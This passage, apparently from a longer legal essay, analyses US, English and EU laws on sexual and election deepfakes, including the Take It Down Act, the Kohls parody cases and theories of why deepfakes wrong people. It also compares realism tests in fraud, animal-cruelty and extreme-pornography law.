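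A separate offence protects minors and carries up to three years in prison. The offender must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The offence can therefore cover a boy who posts a fake nude of a schoolgirl only to humiliate her, even if the image falls outside the federal definition of abuse imagery.

### Removal within 48 hours

The Act also gives victims a remedy that does not depend on finding the culprit. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must let people report intimate pictures of themselves published without their consent. They must remove a reported picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

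The duty applies to any "intimate visual depiction" and does not mention forgeries or realism. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the duty may therefore cover more content than the criminal offence. A woman could perhaps get a crudely altered image of herself removed even though publishing it was not a crime under the Act.

Platforms have good reason to remove images that may or may not be lawful. The Act protects a platform that takes down a lawful image in good faith, and does not require it to hear from the person who posted the image. This helps victims, but someone who wants a lawful image removed could misuse these rules.

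The Take It Down Act does not expressly let victims sue. Victims have had a federal claim over real intimate images since 2022, but *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says it is unsettled whether that claim covers forgeries. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would clearly let victims sue over forgeries. It would allow $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 where the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it would also cover some people who make a forgery without publishing it.

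### Enforcement so far

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported in April that he had pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The forgery offence carries at most two years, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a deepfake alone.

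Two cases from May 2026 are closer to what Congress intended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes charges against Cornelius Shannon, who allegedly published 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez, who allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures. The charges do not establish guilt, and each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

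In June, federal agents seized two web addresses belonging to CFAKE, a site that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. This was the first such seizure under the Act. French police arrested someone in Nice over the site on 10 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

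The removal duty took effect in May 2026. Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites complaints about any platform that misses the 48-hour deadline.

### Sharing and creating in England and Wales

English law covers more conduct and requires less proof. Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. An image counts if it appears to be a photograph or film, however it was made.

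Prosecutors do not have to prove that the sharer meant harm or that the victim suffered any. A sharer who meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or who acted for sexual gratification, commits a more serious offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

Creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent has been a separate offence since February 2026, and so has asking someone else to create one. Such an image appears to be a photograph or film of the person but is wholly or partly fake. The creator commits the offence even without showing the image to anyone, but a reasonable excuse is a defence.

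A man who generates a sexual picture of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop commits a crime under English law, but he commits no offence under the US Take It Down Act unless he publishes it and either causes harm or intends to. English law therefore comes closer to treating the use of her likeness as the wrong.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences of taking an intimate picture without consent and of copying one that a person shared only temporarily. It lets courts order convicted offenders to delete images, and it gives platforms a 48-hour removal deadline like the American one. It also extends the time limit for prosecuting simple sharing to three years after the offence, provided prosecutors bring the case within six months of having enough evidence. The extension matters because a woman may discover a deepfake long after somebody posts it.

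### American states

By July 2025 at least 26 states penalised sexual deepfakes, according to a review by the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Their laws differ in how they treat realism and deception.

California's Civil Code lets people sue over sexually explicit material in which digital techniques make them appear to give a performance they never gave. The code states that a disclaimer saying they took no part is not a defence. New York has a similar civil law, including a similar rule on disclaimers.

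Virginia's criminal law covers a nude or sexual image "created by any means whatsoever" if the person is recognisable and the defendant spread it maliciously, intending to coerce, harass or intimidate. The law has no realism test, so even a crude alteration can qualify. Because it requires malice and intent, it probably does not cover a convincing deepfake that a fan shares out of admiration, even if it upsets the woman depicted.

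The original Texas offence, passed in 2023, covered only videos made "with the intent to deceive". That wording would have excused people who openly present their videos as fake, such as the operators of a site that advertises them that way.

### Sobel's argument about forgery

Texas's wording was unusual, but the idea behind it is common. *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026) argues that legislators use the wrong vocabulary in these laws. They ban "digital forgeries," "false" images, or images "indistinguishable" from authentic ones, as if the problem were that viewers might be misled. Yet the typical law also covers images that mislead nobody. In most states, a person who posts a deepfake and says plainly that it is fake is still liable.

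Falsehood therefore cannot be what makes the picture wrongful, and Sobel considers whether another established legal wrong fits better. In Noti-Victor's account of a 2024 draft, none does:

- Defamation and "false light", a privacy claim about offensive misrepresentation, both require a false statement.
- The privacy claim for disclosing intimate facts requires the facts to be true.
- The right of publicity mostly concerns commercial uses of a person's image.
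- "Appropriation", the claim for using someone's identity, comes closest, but usually requires that the defendant gained some advantage.

Sobel concludes that anti-deepfake laws really punish a type of appropriation, but only in the most offensive cases, where the material is pornographic and manipulates a person's realistic likeness. In Sobel's view, the wrong is the outrageous use of the person's image, whether or not anyone believes the picture is real. Sobel thinks legislators are right to address this wrong because such pictures do harm regardless of their truth.

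The next step relies on semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished an index, which is physically connected to the thing it stands for, from an icon, which only resembles it. A photograph of a sexual act is an index because light from the act produced it. A deepfake of such an act is an icon, like a drawing. Because the deepfake depicts something that did not happen, a good reason to ban the photograph may not be a good reason to ban the deepfake.

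State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, mainly because those laws protect privacy. Prosecutors in a deepfake case cannot simply apply the same reasoning. Someone who publishes a secret recording of a couple exposes their private life, but the maker of a deepfake knows no more about the subject's private life than anyone else and so has nothing private to expose.

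If the laws ban depictions for being outrageous, they resemble bans on flag burning, and American courts are hostile to punishing expression on that ground. The First Amendment generally protects a written sexual story about a real person, however disturbing, and Sobel asks how a deepfake that deceives nobody is different. Noti-Victor suggests that a deepfake's visual realism may make it harmful enough for courts to accept a ban. That is plausible, but a court would want evidence that realistic pictures affect people this way.

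Sobel accuses courts of avoiding the problem by treating fictional pictures as factual records. The *Bach* decision supports the charge, since the judges called an altered picture of a boy a "lasting record". But in Anderson's case, the same appeals court relied on the injury to the girl without treating the picture as a record. That reasoning could also apply to an adult, though judges may find the interest in protecting children more compelling.

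### Ross on reputation

Ross (2026), in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, is more favorable to describing deepfakes as false. Victims often have no statute to sue under, but ordinary defamation law may already help them. A defamation claim requires a false and defamatory communication about the victim that reaches other people. Ross argues that a pornographic deepfake will often qualify, because it conveys that the victim posed naked or took part in pornography, and many people would think less of her for that.

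Some judges in defamation cases ask whether a statement *should* lower a person in others' eyes, as well as whether it would. A judge might say that posing for a nude photograph is not shameful, so a false claim that a woman did so cannot defame her. Ross warns that this well-meant reasoning leaves the victim without a remedy, even though she may suffer because her employer or neighbours hold the prejudice that the judge declines to recognise.

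This is a persuasive reply to judges, but it limits the theory to images that someone might take as fact. Ross describes "alarmingly convincing" deepfakes. If everyone knows an image is synthetic, there may be no false statement to sue over.

### Benn on consent

The philosopher Benn tries to explain why a person may object to the making of an intimate deepfake, even before anyone else has seen it. She starts with real pornography and argues that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent. Agreeing to sex does not mean agreeing to be filmed, so secretly filming a couple in a holiday flat wrongs them even if the sex was consensual.

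She then asks what makes an image "of" someone, and finds two connections. The first is that people can recognise the person in the image. The second is a material connection, because the image derives from a photograph of the person and so from light that their body reflected. This material connection can exist without recognition, as in a photograph that is blurred or shows only the person's feet.

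Both connections can remain after a photograph is edited. Photographers have altered pictures since the nineteenth century, and putting a filter on a sexual photograph does not remove the need for consent. Benn writes that "fictions can wrong real people," and editing can itself create the need for consent, as when someone adds sexual content to a woman's ordinary holiday picture and turns it into pornography of her.

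Sobel and Benn both draw on Peirce. Sobel calls a deepfake an icon because the event it shows never happened, while Benn points out that it still carries a physical trace of the woman whose photograph was used to make it. Both can be right, because the picture records her face but not the act. Benn's account also suggests a difference between a deepfake and a written fantasy, which uses no photograph of anyone. But the account does not help a prosecutor who relies on privacy, because Benn agrees that a deepfake made from a public photograph does not intrude on anything private.

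Benn's theory is most demanding for pictures that are kept private. It implies that making a deepfake is wrong even if the maker deletes it an hour later, and presumably that making a collage in a teenager's diary is wrong too. Benn is writing about what wrongs a person, which need not always be a crime, but the English creation offence comes close to enacting her view, at least for pictures that look like photographs.

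Benn also accepts that the material connection can be too weak to support a claim. If a forger takes one pixel from a photograph of a woman to set a figure's skin colour, the woman probably has no claim. Benn leaves open where the line falls, and anyone applying her argument to a generator's training data would have to draw it.

### The same image with and without a label

Suppose a man generates a photorealistic sexual image of a former colleague and posts it on a public forum without a caption. A week later he reposts the same file with the caption "AI-generated". She did not agree to either post, and both distress her.

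The table shows whether he would be liable under each law and whether the post would be a wrong under each theory, assuming each law's other conditions are met.

| Law or theory | No label | Marked "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, publishing | Yes | Probably |
| Take It Down Act, removal | Yes | Yes |
| DEFIANCE bill | Yes | Yes, expressly |
| England and Wales, sharing | Yes | Yes |
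| England and Wales, creating | Yes | Yes |
| California, civil claim | Yes | Yes, expressly |
| Virginia | If he meant to coerce, harass or intimidate | On the same condition |
| Ross: defamation | Yes | Usually not |
| Sobel: outrageous use of a likeness | Yes | Yes |
| Benn: consent | Yes | Yes |

The Take It Down Act is the hardest to interpret because it does not mention labels. If "indistinguishable" describes how the picture looks, a caption saying it is fake makes no difference, but if the word describes what a reasonable person would believe on seeing the whole post, the caption means the picture is not a forgery.

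The first reading is better, because the definition compares one picture with another, and the second reading would let anyone escape the law by typing a two-word label. But courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A defence lawyer could also argue that the DEFIANCE bill uses almost the same definition and then adds that a label makes no difference, which would be unnecessary if the definition already meant that. A label stamped across the picture itself would be harder still for prosecutors, since it is part of what a viewer sees "as a whole".

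The CFAKE seizure comes closest to testing whether a disclaimer matters. According to the affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), the site's opening page described its contents as "digitally retouched and altered photos" that were not meant as a true representation of anyone. The site also invited upset celebrities to get in touch so that its operators could "work it out", which the investigator used as evidence that nobody had sought consent beforehand. She called the pictures digital forgeries throughout without discussing whether the disclaimer mattered, and the judge issued the warrant.

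That is weak authority, because a judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant and does not hear from the other side. Still, prosecutors evidently think that a label does not protect a publisher.

Hernandez's case could raise the point more sharply. Prosecutors say his albums contained ordinary pictures that morph into sexual ones. A viewer who watches clothes disappear from a photograph can hardly think he is seeing a recording, even if he would believe the last frame was real had he seen it alone.

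### Whether a label reduces the harm

The Senate's bill includes a finding that labels do not mitigate the harm to the people depicted, but cites no study for it. The CFAKE affidavit gives one example. A woman told investigators that she had not consented to the pictures of her on the site, and the investigator concluded that publishing them had caused her psychological harm despite the disclaimer.

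The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked a representative sample of American adults to judge descriptions of deepfake videos. Labelling a deepfake as fictional made people think it less wrongful, unless it was pornographic. This contrast shows that people object to sexual deepfakes for some reason other than deception, as Sobel's theory would predict.

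But public condemnation doesn't measure how much victims suffer. Measuring a label's effect on victims would require comparing people whose deepfakes circulated with labels to people whose deepfakes circulated without them, and no study seems to have done this. A label probably reduces some injuries, such as losing a job because an employer believed the picture, but does little for humiliation or fear. Even the first benefit may not last, because the next person to copy the image can leave out the caption.

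### The constitutional cases

Labeling a deepfake as synthetic also takes away the government's most familiar constitutional argument, which is that American law allows states to punish some harmful lies. A man who truthfully calls his picture synthetic has not lied, so the government has to argue that the picture injures the woman whatever viewers believe. Sobel expects a dispute over that argument.

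The leading case in 2026 concerns the tools that make intimate deepfakes rather than the images themselves. Minnesota legislators voted almost unanimously to fine companies up to $500,000 each time they let a user "nudify" a picture of a real person, a practice the EU's AI Act also targets. xAI, supported by the US Justice Department, sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused in early September to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and left the free-speech question for later.

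The Eighth Circuit is now reviewing Minnesota's law. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the case to depend on what a company must know before a state can hold it liable, because the law requires no guilty state of mind. The judges could answer that question without ruling on whether a deepfake that deceives nobody is protected speech.

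## Election fakes, impersonation and depictions of cruelty

Labeling a candidate's fake speech "AI-generated" may remove most of the harm, because voters who know she never gave the speech aren't misled. The same label does little to reduce the harm to a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake. Sobel argues that a sexual deepfake wrongs someone even if it fools nobody. That argument doesn't carry over to election fakes, where the complaint is usually only about deception, so legislators have good reason to include a realism test in election laws.

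British laws on violent pornography also include realism tests, although deception is less obviously a concern there. The American law on films of animal cruelty has no such test.

### What election laws cover

In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" media about elections. The term meant audio or images deliberately created or altered by computer so that they "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law covered a fake of a candidate only if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

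Minnesota's 2023 law defines a "deep fake" as a recording or image that shows someone saying or doing something they never said or did, and is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. The law makes it a crime to share one shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent, to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must know, or have reason to know, that it is fake. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed on behalf of two people challenging the law.

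Both laws depend on what an ordinary viewer would believe. This is the right standard for elections, because ordinary viewers are the people a fake might mislead. It is awkward in the federal definition of abuse imagery, where the difficulty is what experts can prove in court.

Other parts of the two laws are less suited to preventing deception. California's law did not cover flattering fakes, although a fabricated clip of a candidate pulling a child from a river misleads voters as much as a fabricated insult. Minnesota's law covers flattering fakes but excuses any fake that the depicted person agreed to, so a candidate can approve a false clip of himself. Consent matters for sexual deepfakes because the person shown is the one harmed. Minnesota legislators passed the election offence between two provisions on sexual deepfakes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*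 (2024), which may explain the consent condition.

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of election fakes rather than banning them. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Since August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial. The duty applies whatever the fake depicts, and regulators do not have to show that it was likely to hurt anybody. But it does not bind private individuals who make a fake speech for non-professional reasons, and some of the most widely shared election fakes could come from them.

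### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns faced no federal rules on AI and no consensus among the states before the November 2026 midterms, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 percent of the ads.

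By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose that AI was used, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

That figure measures missing labels, not deception. Some campaigns used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage, and a generated picture of a closed factory doesn't misrepresent what an opponent said. Others faked an opponent's words, as in a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A law requiring labels on both kinds of advertisement would burden the first with little benefit to voters.

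### One parody in two courts

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's version. Kohls sued to block election deepfake laws in California and Minnesota, and Franson joined him in the Minnesota case.

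In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge ruled for Kohls in his challenge to California's AB 2839 (Mendez, 2025). The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, but held that the law restricted far more speech than that interest required.

California had compared the law to fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed as a result, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. It also let anyone who received a fake sue, even over a repost, whereas only the injured person can sue for defamation. And it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in the result.

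California could have used narrower means, such as existing defamation claims, fact-checking or a ban limited to falsehoods about when and where to vote. The state's expert said fakes spread too fast for governments to counter them. Mendez was not persuaded, because the challengers had evidence that crowdsourced corrections already worked on a large scale.

AB 2839 exempted parody only if it carried a disclaimer, which would have filled the whole screen in many videos. Judge Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". State lawyers answered that the ban did not cover parody because parody doesn't pretend to be authentic. But they had earlier told Mendez that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. Any realism test has this problem with parody, since a good impression is funny partly because it sounds right, and some of the audience will always miss the joke.

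The EU's AI Act is more lenient toward evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, requiring only disclosure that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. A line in the closing credits might be enough. An American court that followed Judge Mendez could still strike down such a requirement, because he applied strict scrutiny to compelled labels as well as bans.

Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, that would have required platforms to remove fakes of candidates that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). In their March 2026 brief, the challengers defend the ruling on AB 2655, but it is less clear whether the state is also defending AB 2839. The court does not seem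 to have ruled yet.

### Minnesota's answer

The Eighth Circuit took a different approach to the same video in February 2026, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Chief Judge Steven Colloton reasoned that a parody label signals to viewers that the statements are not to be taken as fact, so a labelled parody is not a deep fake under Minnesota's definition. Kohls therefore faced no threat from the law and had no standing to challenge it. Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could have believed the unlabelled version she shared. She was still denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months to challenge the law, which she had voted for.

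Under this reading, the same file can be lawful when posted with a label and arguably criminal when reposted without one. That is the right result if the harm is deception, since the second audience saw no label. Kohls's lawyers object that the statute has no exception for labels and that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title on YouTube but not in the video itself. They have a point about the wording. They also make the practical complaint that a satirist cannot know which jokes a prosecutor will consider adequately labelled.

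Colloton also wrote the opinion in Anderson's case, where he held that an altered picture can hurt a child no matter how unconvincing it is. The injury here is different, so he was right to treat realism as decisive even though it was irrelevant in Anderson's case. Defence lawyers may try to apply his reading of "so realistic" to the similar wording of the Take It Down Act, but courts should be slow to accept that argument.

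Minnesota's law remains in force, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s separate challenge. In December 2025 the trial judge in X's case rejected one of the company's claims because it had no evidence that it spread fakes to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The state's attorney general has asked her to dismiss X's amended challenge, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

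If the constitutional question comes up, Minnesota will need evidence that fact-checking and rebuttal are not enough to counter election fakes. The state first offered a sworn declaration to that effect from the misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, but it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded the declaration.

Courts in other states have mostly agreed with Mendez. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In Montana, three candidates complained after a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. The state's regulator decided that the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. The judge still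 blocked enforcement of the law in September, but only against the committee and its treasurer (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). A voter could easily have believed one of those pictures, so the next person who makes one can't rely much on the regulator's decision that these were satire.

A ban on false voting dates or polling places, which Mendez suggested, would have a better chance, though even narrow laws can run into difficulty. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, in an opinion by Stras (2026), sided with a group of Minnesotans who wanted to say that certain felons cannot vote and feared prosecution under a different state law on false election speech. The decision need not rule out the narrower ban, because there is more room for honest disagreement about who is legally entitled to vote than about the date of an election.

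### Real footage dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also help politicians deny real events. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched video of it. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments predate today's video generators, and viewers who expect fakes may now doubt real footage, as Tan's participants doubted real photographs.

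Election deepfake laws do not cover this kind of lie because they apply only to fake media, and this lie involves none. Labels might help if campaigns used them consistently, since voters could then trust unlabeled footage more. When most AI advertisements carry no disclosure, as in the midterms, voters can learn almost nothing from a missing label.

### Cloned voices and faces

Fraud also depends on deception, but it needs no realism test, which would only give unconvincing impostors a defence. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about US$25 million after a video call with what looked like colleagues. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, the crime is to make a false representation dishonestly, intending to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. The imitation doesn't have to be good, and nobody has to believe it. American wire fraud law similarly punishes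 the scheme, whether or not it deceives anyone.

An election law can't easily copy this, because the First Amendment protects many political lies that don't cheat anyone out of money. Older laws produced mixed results in the case of the New Hampshire robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for using a false caller ID, but in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

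### Cruelty to animals on film

Robert Stevens sold videos of dogfights, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison under a 1999 federal law against depictions of animal cruelty. Congress had aimed the law at "crush videos", in which people torture small animals for viewers' sexual gratification. But the law covered much more, including films of any animal killing that was illegal where the film was sold. Since hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., the law could apply to an ordinary hunting video sold there.

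The Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Stevens* by eight votes to one. The majority called the government's proposal to weigh the value of a category of speech against its social costs "startling and dangerous". The Court did not decide whether Congress could pass a law banning only crush videos.

In 2010, Congress passed a statute covering obscene films and images of "actual conduct" in which someone seriously injures a living mammal, bird, reptile or amphibian. Making or distributing such material carries up to seven years in prison, but possessing it is not an offence under the statute. A federal appeals court upheld the law in *United States v. Richards* in 2014, and Congress extended it to the cruelty itself in 2019.

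The statute requires "actual conduct", so it does not apply to a film in which no animal was harmed, however convincing the film is. Congress therefore treated animals roughly as the 2002 ruling treats children, by making the statute depend on whether the cruelty happened. Prosecutors could still use general obscenity law against someone who sold such a film.

If the law covers only films of real cruelty, a defendant can claim that his film is synthetic. An animal is harder to trace than a child because it can't be matched to a school photograph, and it cannot testify. Legislators could extend the law to films "indistinguishable" from real cruelty, as Congress did for child abuse imagery in 2003, but they would need evidence that prosecutors were losing cases. Since a synthetic film injures no animal and animals have no reputation to lose, the remaining grounds for banning it are the risk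 that it encourages cruelty and the view that it is indecent.

Cheap fakes may not displace the trade in videos of real cruelty either, because customers who pay for a particular act presumably want it to be real. Since 2023, federal prosecutors have charged several Americans over videos in which people in Indonesia tortured monkeys for paying customers.

### Violent pornography in Britain

Possessing "extreme" pornography has been a crime in England and Wales since 2009. The image must portray "in an explicit and realistic way" one of several listed acts, such as one that threatens a person's life. A reasonable person must think that the people or animals in it are real, and the image must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. Parliament added rape to the list of acts in 2015.

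The test is whether the scene looks real, so a film staged by actors can meet it even if nobody was hurt. In 2009 prosecutors dropped a charge against a Welsh man over a clip of a woman and a tiger after someone played it with the sound on and the tiger's speech made clear that it was not a real animal.

Ministers justified the original offence partly by its subject matter's effect on viewers, but conceded in 2005 that research did not allow definite conclusions about that effect. If violent images do encourage violence by arousing people, they might do so even when viewers know they aren't recordings, as with an animated film. If so, the realism test serves mainly to keep cartoons and most art out of the criminal law. That is a decent reason to have the test, but it is based on free expression and has little to do with the harm.

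The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the law to pornography showing strangulation or incest. The strangulation offence repeats the requirement that the portrayal be explicit and realistic and that the people in it seem real. The performers are often consenting adults, and those in incest pornography are usually unrelated, so the main justification for both offences is what viewers might learn or copy.

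### When a realism test fits

A realism requirement fits a law when the harm comes from somebody believing the fake, but not when it comes from using a person's likeness or from the content itself. One can check this by asking whether the harm would still occur if the item were unmistakably labelled as fake.

| Harm | Would an honest label remove it? | Should the law test for realism? |
|---|---|---|
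| Voters misled by a fake speech | Mostly, as long as the label stays on | Yes |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Yes, but no fraudster would use one | Unnecessary, because the lie is already the crime |
| Sexual deepfake of a real adult | Mostly not | No |
| Cruelty to an animal during filming | No | No, the question is whether an animal was hurt |
| Pornography that arouses viewers to violence | Probably not | Not because of the harm, though perhaps to protect art |

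A legislature can still add a realism test for another reason, such as helping prosecutors or exempting cartoonists. It should state that reason, because a test meant to help prosecutors needs different wording from one meant to protect voters.

This rule is hard to apply to strangulation pornography. Ministers argued that such films had made strangulation seem a normal part of sex, and that young people were copying it. A viewer who copies it knows he is watching performers and doesn't have to believe that a particular event took place, so an "AI-generated" label would probably not deter him. Realism still seems to matter, because a cartoon would be much less likely to mislead him. Few people look to cartoons to learn what a body can survive. A photorealistic generated film may be the most misleading of all, because its figures cannot be injured and can always appear to recover.

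Viewers' beliefs matter here too, but these are beliefs about what people commonly do and whether it is safe. The rule has to allow for them as well as for beliefs about a single event. The British wording suits them fairly well because the test is whether the people look real, not whether viewers would think the act had happened. A label warning that strangulation can kill would address the harm more directly than one saying the film was computer-generated.
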